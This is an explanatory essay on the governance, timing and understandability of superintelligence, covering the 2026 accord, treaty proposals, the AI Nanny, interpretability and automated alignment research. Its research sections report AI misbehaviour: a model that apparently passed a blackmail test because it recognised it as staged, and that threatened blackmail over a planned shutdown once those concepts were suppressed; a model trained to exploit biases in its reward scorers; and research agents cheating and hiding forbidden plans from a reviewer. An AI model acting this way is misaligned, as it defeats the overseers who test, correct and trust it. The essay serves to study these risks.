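On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns advanced AI in general, despite its name. On the same day, Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

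The accord fits on one page and leaves decisions to the companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor checks both. Finally, a committee of independent board members reads the audit reports and makes the company fix any problems.

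The committee can therefore overrule the company's managers, but nobody outside the company can overrule the committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement. Even a strict committee could stop only its own company, so the most optimistic company would still decide when the first launch happened. The four layers are also designed to find and fix faults in a company's controls, which is a narrower task than deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence yet.

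On 3 December the companies agreed to create the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

The government may still take a larger role. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force has asked the president's science advisers to study the control of models, among other dangers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force may consider requiring companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. This requirement would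 give officials more evidence, but they would need separate authority to stop a launch.

### A treaty between governments

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would take the decision away from companies and give it to a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. It would limit training runs and research that brought superintelligence closer, and ban research that made compliance harder to verify. No company could lawfully break these rules, even if it was confident that its system was safe.

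During the halt, officials would mainly need evidence about how much computing each project used and what its researchers were doing. They could enforce the limits without judging whether a particular system was aligned. Their everyday decisions would therefore be easier than an embedded evaluator's, but they would probably stop some harmless work.

The hard judgement would be when to end the halt. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, and governments might disagree about when that was. Suppose both the United States and China had to approve a launch, and each made independent errors at the rates in the earlier example. They would allow the bad launch about 3 per cent of the time and block the good one 29 per cent of the time. Two vetoes would block the good launch far less often than five, but most of the world would have no say.

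Each country could also leave the treaty and launch alone, since no higher authority could force the United States or China to stay. If either would do so whenever it became optimistic enough, the chance of a bad launch would return to 29 per cent. The treaty would therefore work only if both countries preferred a mutual halt to a race and each could check that the other was complying. Scher and colleagues make verification central for this reason, and admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help them trust each other but wouldn't let either block the other's launches.

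## What full understanding would mean and whether it can be reached

Understanding superintelligence can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others. This matters because critics often treat the conditions MIRI and others set for ending a halt as a demand to wait until people fully understand superintelligence.

### Four grades of understanding

From the most demanding to the least, people might want:

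- **Proof:** a mathematical proof that the system will stay safe however much it improves itself.
- **Mechanism:** an account of the internal processes that make the system act as it does, good enough to predict what it would do in new situations.
- **Regularity:** well-tested generalisations about how such systems behave, without an account of why.
- **Margin:** safeguards strong enough to absorb errors that nobody has identified, without a theory of the system.

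People often trust their lives to observed regularities and safety margins. General anaesthetics have been in use since the 1840s, and doctors still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Doctors rely on regularities from millions of earlier operations. The Brooklyn Bridge shows the value of a margin. Its designers made the cables about six times as strong as necessary. In 1878 its engineers discovered that a contractor had been supplying bad wire, and much of it was already in place. They calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary, so they left the bad wire in and added some good wire.

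Neither method carries over easily to superintelligence. Anaesthetists can rely on experience because the next patient is much like the last, but the first AI able to overpower people would differ from every earlier one in that crucial respect. A bridge's safety margin works partly because traffic doesn't look for the weakest cable, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in a thousand if their failures are independent. The failures of three human supervisors may not be independent, since an AI that could talk its way past one could probably talk its way past all three.

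### What advocates of waiting ask for

Some people have asked for proof that an AI would be safe. Goertzel described Yudkowsky's early ideal as an AI guaranteed, or nearly guaranteed, to stay friendly while it improved itself to massively superhuman intelligence. In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. But in his later debate with Ball, Tegmark asked only that a company show the calculated risk is below a limit, which it could do without a proof.

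Others ask for less, or don't say what they would accept. The Statement on Superintelligence requires a scientific consensus but doesn't specify how well scientists must understand the system. MIRI wants a solution to the alignment problem. It distrusts results from weaker systems, so knowing regularities alone probably wouldn't satisfy it, and it might need something close to knowledge of the mechanism. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. That would make little sense if they thought the necessary knowledge was unattainable.

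Goertzel's journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a delay until humanity "more fully understands" how to make the transition go well. This is a much weaker condition than full understanding. Few advocates of waiting seem to want full understanding, so showing that it is impossible would leave most of their case intact. Critics would have to show that even *enough* understanding is unattainable or would take too long.

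### The limits of proof

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Some people conclude from this that nobody can ever verify that an AI is safe.

An example shows why Rice's theorem is true. Imagine a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever launch a missile. Someone could take any program that launches no missiles and add an instruction at the end to launch one. The new program would launch a missile only if the original program finished, so the checker could be used to tell whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

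But developers only need to check the program they want to run, and they can write it in a way that makes checking easier. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about twenty person-years. A checker could also reject any program it couldn't verify. It would reject some safe programs but never approve a dangerous one, which Rice's theorem allows.

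Today's AI models are hard to verify for a more ordinary reason: they have too many possible inputs to check. A network always finishes calculating its next word, so in principle someone could test every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs that are only ten words long. Proofs about a network therefore need some structure that rules out many inputs at once, and training doesn't reliably produce such structure.

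A proof also requires an exact definition of "safe". Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe a machine programmed to satisfy as many human preferences as possible. It might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Its makers could prove that it met its specification, and the result would still be terrible. A narrow property, such as never sending data out of a particular building, is easier to define, but a system could have many such properties and still be dangerous.

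Self-improvement adds another difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI builds a successor only after proving that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that a consistent AI can't prove this about a successor that reasons by the same rules. It can prove this about a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the problem. An AI could also avoid it by accepting strong evidence in place of proof, as people do when they trust one another's reasoning, but then its makers would no longer have a guarantee of safety.

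### Explanations that nobody could follow

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, went further in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), arguing that for some decisions by an advanced AI, no explanation could be both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. A decision may depend on billions of numbers, so a complete explanation would be too long to follow and a shorter one would leave something out. He has also argued that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, because anyone who could would be just as smart.

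People can predict general facts about how a system will behave without predicting each thing it will do. Even the world champion can't predict the moves of the best chess programs, but a beginner can predict that they will beat him and won't make an illegal move. Safety requires general predictions like these. People need to know that a superintelligence won't kill them, even if they don't know how it will cure cancer.

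The chess comparison helps Yampolskiy's critics less than it first appears, because the rules of chess limit what a program can do on the board, while nobody has a complete list of the actions open to a superintelligence. An explanation that correctly accounted for 99 per cent of a system's decisions might also omit the important part, such as the circumstances in which the system would act against its makers.

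Yampolskiy therefore makes a strong case that full understanding cannot be reached, but a weaker case that sufficient understanding cannot. In their earlier survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy called several approaches promising, including confining an AI and building one that only answers questions. Neither requires a complete explanation of every decision.

Even if nobody could ever understand a superintelligence well enough, it wouldn't follow that someone should launch one now. Waiting for understanding would be pointless, but launching would be just as dangerous. Yampolskiy himself concludes that people shouldn't build superintelligence at all. Those who want to go ahead must also argue that a permanent ban would be worse.

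### Learning by building

Ball's objection that researchers can learn only by building is a different reason for not waiting. The sociologist David Collingridge described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widely used that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

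In 2011 Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have an explicit list of goals that programmers could write and inspect. Developers instead built large networks whose goals, if they have any, nobody wrote down. Alignment theorists who had spent the years in between studying explicit goals would have learned less about today's models than someone who could experiment on one.

Bostrom uses the same idea in his model of launch timing. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which design will matter. Once it exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall".

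Bostrom divides the period after such a system exists into four phases. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years, because researchers have solved the easier problems. After that, it stays very slow. If he is right, people could learn more from a short pause with the finished system than from a much longer wait without it. The best length for that pause depends on the other risks and on whose interests count.

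These phases are assumptions. Bostrom has reasons for them, but there is no earlier superintelligence from which to measure the rates. The phases are plausible if researchers can keep the system under control while they study it. But if it can already overpower them, they may be unable to recover from the first failure. Letting it help with safety research would give it more chances to do harm, and the researchers would have to decide whether to trust its answers before knowing whether it was aligned.

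Engineers usually learn from failures because most people survive them. When two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal cracked. Later designers used the findings. Nobody would be left to investigate a failure that killed everyone.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct easily. For AI, this supports building and studying stronger systems only as long as people can still shut them down. But it is hard to know which system will be the last one they can control, so researchers need some understanding of the next system before they build it.

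### Two nuclear calculations

People have to rely on theory when the first failure could leave no chance to try again. American physicists did this before the first test of an atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse and that the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's estimate. Further calculations indicated that the heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. The first test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere.

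They were right, but not completely certain. Teller's report on the question, written with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, is dated 1946, after the United States had exploded several atomic bombs. It concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

A later calculation, for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, was badly wrong. When the United States detonated the bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. More than half the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had expected to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died six months later.

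The two calculations differed in how accurate they had to be. Before Trinity, the physicists needed only to show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. They could make assumptions that favoured ignition and check that the reaction would still die out, so moderate errors wouldn't have changed the answer. The designers of Castle Bravo needed an accurate figure, and leaving out one reaction was enough to make it wrong. Ord discusses both cases in *The Precipice*. He doesn't conclude that the danger at Trinity was 50 per cent, but he doesn't think one success and one failure is a good enough record to stake humanity's future on.

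AI developers can sometimes argue as the Trinity physicists did. If a model clearly lacks the ability to take over, it can't do so whatever its aims are, and a moderate error in estimating its ability won't matter. Developers can't argue this way about a superintelligence, because it would be able to take over. They would have to show that it wouldn't do so, and they have no established theory of AI motives comparable to the physics of 1945.

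A very low calculated risk may also say little about the true risk, because the calculation could be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg recommend adding the two possibilities together:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of launching a superintelligence at one in a million. If one in a hundred such arguments contains a serious flaw, and the risk is one in ten when it does, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a billion would hardly change that total, but having independent teams look for flaws might lower it a lot.

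### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny" to gain time for such work while protecting humanity from other dangers. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to prevent both dangerous technologies and a full takeoff. It would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would also work to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

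His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. Building an AI Nanny is much easier than building an AI that is very likely to bring about a good Singularity.
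5. Permanent or very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

Goertzel considered the first four premises likely but not certain, and described the fifth as a value judgement. The first is hard to reconcile with the plan, because installing the Nanny would require either one party to impose it on everyone or far more cooperation between governments than exists today. Governments that could agree to hand power to an AI might also be able to agree on a treaty like Scher and colleagues'. Goertzel could answer, from his third premise, that officials might be too slow to enforce a treaty as technology spread. The strength of that answer depends on how easily inspectors can track the computing that advanced AI requires.

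Goertzel suggested that if 200 years passed and nobody had solved the hard problems, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for handing over control. If they solved the problems after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. He thought that was tolerable because the Nanny would keep people alive and comfortable in the meantime. If it did, much of the person-affecting case for hurrying would disappear.

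His answer about renewal shows a weakness in the design. The Nanny's mandate ends on a set date, whether or not anyone is ready. People would have to notice in time that the problems remained unsolved and arrange another term, so they would still have to judge whether a takeoff was premature. If they kept renewing the mandate, the delay could become permanent. Goertzel's journal paper allows for a Nanny designed from the start to prevent a Singularity forever.

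Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection, summarised in LessWrong's entry on the proposal. They argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Its makers would still have to choose safe goals and install them. Goertzel wanted the Nanny to exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed apes, which would make it a superintelligence by most definitions. Switching it on would therefore mean launching a superintelligence, with its own transition risk.

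Goertzel replied that the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigned itself, which the Nanny wouldn't do. This probably does remove one serious difficulty. But he conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be much harder if its designers poorly understood how it represented things, as they might if they had copied the human brain. Today's models are closer to that case than to the explicit, goal-based designs he preferred. He also offered no remedy, only "Oops," if people discovered a fatal flaw soon after switching the Nanny on and couldn't undo the mistake.

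How much the objection matters depends on the risks. Suppose that launching an ordinary superintelligence today carries a 50 per cent transition risk, and that 200 years of work would cut this to 5 per cent. If the Nanny carried a 20 per cent risk, humanity would have a 76 per cent chance of surviving both launches, compared with 50 per cent if it launched the superintelligence today. But if the Nanny required nearly the same knowledge as the superintelligence and carried a 45 per cent risk, the chance of surviving both would be only about 52 per cent.

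### How far researchers understand current models

Today's models are much weaker than a Nanny, and researchers understand them only partly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps a Claude model took to reach its answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a new method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes in a model's internal activity affect what it is likely to say, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. When a pattern is present, its word is available to the model, even if it never appears in the output.

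The researchers could then change the patterns and see what happened. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active before Claude answered "8". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6", which shows that the pattern helped produce the answer.

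The method also worked on models with planted flaws. Other researchers had trained one model to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers. The patterns for "reward" and "bias" were active in it even on ordinary requests, but neither appeared in an unmodified model. This is promising for safety testing, although the researchers already knew the flaw. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice those two words among more ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

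In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down. But its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the scenario's emails, and when researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing them may have disturbed its reasoning in other ways, but the result suggests that it had passed the test partly because it recognised it as one.

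Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make a prediction. If a model reasons with things it might say, training it to reflect honestly when someone interrupts a task should make it more honest even when nobody interrupts. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on one test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on another, where 1 is the most dishonest. Suppressing the concepts that the training had added largely reversed the improvement. These results are what we would expect if the account had begun to describe a mechanism.

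This research is still at an early stage. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, Claude could still write fluently and recall facts, but it could hardly reason in several steps. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. Anthropic doesn't know what determines which concepts become active in this way. It calls the method imperfect, but Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on another model. A superintelligence might also reason with concepts that people have no words for.

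### Automated alignment research

AI could speed up the work of understanding AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. They couldn't see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

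For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved results on a test they hadn't been trying to pass. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans couldn't. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky.

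Chen and colleagues then tested whether a model could align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what developers might one day need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about sixty hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The two models were very close in ability, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable one.

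These experiments mainly produce regularities. The agents found training methods that improved scores and wrote up how each method worked, but they didn't have to explain why a model had been deceptive. They also needed a known, measurable fault to work on, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to aim at when a fault is unknown or too rare to test for. Some faults might appear only after days of work, so each experiment would take much longer than the half-hour of training these experiments allowed. Alignment could then advance more slowly than ability, which is usually easier to measure.

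A monitor identified cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, the monitor used the same model as the agents, and the count includes only the cheating it caught.

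Honest agents could mislead people too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. If the programme found no solution, people would at least know it had failed. But it might instead produce research and a safety assessment that looked convincing and contained a serious error. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so both the people and the agents might miss the error. People would then stop waiting because they wrongly believed they understood enough.

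## The argument that superintelligence is humanity's best chance of survival

Some people would launch a superintelligence before anyone understood it well, because they doubt that humanity will last long without one. This argument is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He used "ultraintelligent machine" to mean a superintelligence.

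Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped Britain break German codes. Barrat, a documentary maker, suggests in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good hoped a cleverer machine would rescue people again, this time from the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. Good said the machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often leave out when they quote him. People would therefore have to trust the machine's instructions before they had it under control.

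By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a short autobiography written for an award, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He also noted that he had written the original sentence during the Cold War, so he may have thought the other dangers had since receded.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

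Yudkowsky made a similar reversal much earlier in life. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He feared that people might use machines that build things atom by atom as weapons. He wanted a self-redesigning AI to arrive before those weapons, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. If governments tried to regulate AI, he expected his side to fight the rules or evade them.

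He defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. Taken literally, this definition excludes the killing of every human by an AI, because the AI would still exist. But he counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he gave up this plan in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realised it would have killed everyone. Until then he had accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but had believed that a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. He had also built careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge. He now thought his only safe rule would have been to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe, because clever arguments for going ahead don't protect anyone if the danger is real.

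Waiting for full understanding is right for someone who can wait safely, which Bostrom's heart patient can't. But Yudkowsky thought nearly every step towards superintelligence would be disastrous.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on the essay that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AI before the other dangers arrive unless it leads to a better outcome than they would.

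In 2002, Yudkowsky changed his estimate of how likely a hurried project was to produce an AI that would protect people, but he continued to believe that an aligned superintelligence would do so. In 2010, he and his colleagues expected that a well-designed superintelligence could avert nuclear risks over the long term, and they thought the prospect of such benefits would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. He was nevertheless calling for a treaty by 2025.

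### Bostrom's argument about order

Bostrom made a more careful case for speed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks anyway. If it comes before advanced nanotechnology, it can protect people from nanotechnology's dangers, but if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive the risks of both. He concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

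Suppose, with invented figures, that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk and superintelligence a 30 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 80 per cent of 70 per cent, or 56 per cent.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, objects that researchers could use the extra years to make superintelligence safer. If they cut its risk to 10 per cent, the later launch would give humanity a 72 per cent chance of survival, slightly better than the early one. He would rather change the order by slowing the other dangerous technologies, which would leave AI researchers as much time as before. Bostrom later recommended the same policy, calling it differential technological development. This policy requires a great deal of cooperation, because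 every country able to develop a dangerous technology would have to hold back.

Bostrom's argument also depends on superintelligence being more or less inevitable. If people could avoid ever building it, they would face only the 20 per cent risk from nanotechnology in this example and have better odds than with either launch.

### The four premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

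1. The background risk is substantial.
2. An aligned superintelligence would remove most of it.
3. The chance that a superintelligence will be aligned is large enough.
4. No safer protector is available.
5. So superintelligence is humanity's best chance of survival.

### How high the background risk is

Natural dangers provide little reason to hurry. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used our species' survival for about 200,000 years to estimate an upper limit on the yearly chance of natural extinction. They concluded that it is almost certainly below one in 14,000, because at that rate a species would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long. They also concluded that it is probably below one in 87,000, since the chance of lasting that long would then be only about one in ten. The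 longer record of the whole human genus suggests that it is probably below one in 870,000.

One objection is that anyone who makes this calculation must belong to a species that survived, which could make the past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this was unlikely to change their limits much, and the limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals.

The method is of very little use for estimating the risk from newer dangers. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years. Even with a 3 per cent chance of extinction every year, it would have had about a 9 per cent chance of surviving that long, so its survival doesn't rule out a very high risk.

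The best-known figures for dangers that people create are Ord's personal estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
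| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| **Total without AI** | **about 9 in 100** |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

The total risk without AI is roughly 0.1 per cent a year. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by ten years lowers humanity's chance of a good future by about one percentage point. The delay is worth it if it cuts the transition risk by more than that.

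Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If they were all wrong in the same direction, a ten-year delay could add as little as 0.3 of a percentage point of risk or nearly 3 points. The risk may also be spread unevenly over time. If half of it falls in the next twenty years, because people learn to engineer pandemics before they learn to stop them, a delay over those years adds more than twice the average risk.

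Ord's figures may also understate background risk, because he was estimating what would happen in the century he expected, which might include an aligned superintelligence that prevented later disasters. If he implicitly assumed such protection for half the century, the risk without it might be almost double his total.

The figures also include existential catastrophes with survivors, so the 9 per cent is not the chance that humanity dies out. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. About three billion would survive, so Ord's low figure for nuclear war is compatible with a war that kills most people.

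Later estimates of extinction alone are lower than Ord's. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent from engineered pathogens and about 0.5 per cent from nuclear war. The median superforecaster put them at 0.01 and 0.07 per cent. The tournament defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000, which explains some of the difference from Ord. But his estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' median, and the different definition probably can't account for all of that.

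Ord reconsidered his figures in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Neither change affects the argument much, because almost all of his total for background risk comes from engineered pandemics and from dangers he could describe only vaguely. These risks are the main justification for haste, but they also have the least evidence behind them.

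### Whether the danger will pass

A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year might rise or fall over time. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that it will probably do both. In his model, a society divides its workers and researchers between producing things to consume and producing safety. The yearly risk rises with consumption and falls with safety:

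yearly risk = *k* × (consumption)<sup>ε</sup> ÷ (safety)<sup>β</sup>

Here *k* is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it.

When people are poor, they care more about consuming than about a small chance of disaster. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move resources into safety. If ε isn't too much larger than β, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Humanity may now be in the dangerous period, when it is rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but end the dangerous period sooner. If ε is much larger than β, safety can't keep up and a catastrophe will eventually happen whether growth is fast or slow.

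Suppose the dangerous period lasts 200 years, with a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 33 per cent. If faster growth halves the period to 100 years without raising the yearly risk, the total falls to about 18 per cent.

This supports the best-chance argument if superintelligence would greatly speed up growth, but only for dangers that build up with time. Faster growth doesn't help with a danger that comes from making a particular invention, such as superintelligence, because people make it earlier and have less time to prepare. Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that society spends sensibly on safety as it gets richer. Competing companies and governments may not, since each pays for its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

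### What a year of delay changes

McAleese compares what humanity gains and loses from one more year without superintelligence. He guesses that launching a superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a transition risk of about 50 per cent, and that each year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. He sets that reduction against Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, which together add only about 0.003 points of risk a year. If those were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks humanity could wait a thousand years without much extra risk.

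McAleese thinks it is unclear whether delaying AI would help once the risks from other new technologies are included. He puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and Ord's two vaguer categories at about 8 per cent over the century, which is close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI.

But the choice depends on how fast research reduces the risk from AI, whatever the size of that risk. McAleese's own yearly figures favour waiting, even when the risk from the new technologies is included. Their 8 per cent risk, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.08 percentage points a year, while a year of research reduces the risk from AI by a full point.

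The weakest number here is the full point that McAleese credits to alignment research. He calls it very uncertain, but says an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth is good enough for comparing risks. That is true when the comparison covers only nuclear war and asteroids, because waiting then removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. With new technologies included, the ratio is only about 12 to 1. If alignment research were making a tenth of the progress he assumes, waiting would remove barely more risk than it adds.

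If the easiest research comes first, waiting will eventually stop paying. Timing models turn this into a rule for when to launch.

### What an aligned superintelligence could prevent

McAleese makes the premise about protection nearly true by definition, since an aligned superintelligence wouldn't be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to remove other dangers. It might deflect asteroids or help people settle other planets, so that a disaster on Earth would not end civilisation. But these gains would be small, because natural dangers contribute almost nothing to the background risk.

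Engineered pandemics are a better example. A superintelligence might detect a new pathogen within hours and design a vaccine within days. It could do a lot of good even if governments cooperated poorly.

Nuclear war is harder to prevent because it is largely a political problem. Governments know how to dismantle their weapons and choose to keep them. If a superintelligence only gave advice, governments might reject even an excellent disarmament treaty it recommended. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom mentions the possibility of a superintelligence developing weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Whoever controlled that superintelligence could then end the danger of nuclear war by force, and would hold more power than any government ever has. Some people would consider that an existential catastrophe in itself, and Bostrom also warned of a superintelligence that served only a small group.

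There might also be several superintelligences, each aligned with a different government, and they could still help those governments fight each other. They would make better weapons as well as better vaccines, so the background risk might not fall at all. The premise is most plausible if the first superintelligence, or an alliance that controls it, can prevent anyone else from doing serious harm.

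Waiting for superintelligence increases the risk to humanity only by the amount that superintelligence would have removed. If it would remove half of Ord's 9 per cent risk, a ten-year delay adds about half a percentage point, compared with nearly one point if it would remove all of it.

### Why "regardless" hides a premise

People sometimes say that nobody can tell whether a takeoff is premature, but that superintelligence is our best chance of survival regardless. The second claim could be true even if nobody can judge the timing, but only if the superintelligence is aligned, because a misaligned one would not protect anyone. Even if it deflected an asteroid to save its own hardware, it could already have killed the people the asteroid threatened.

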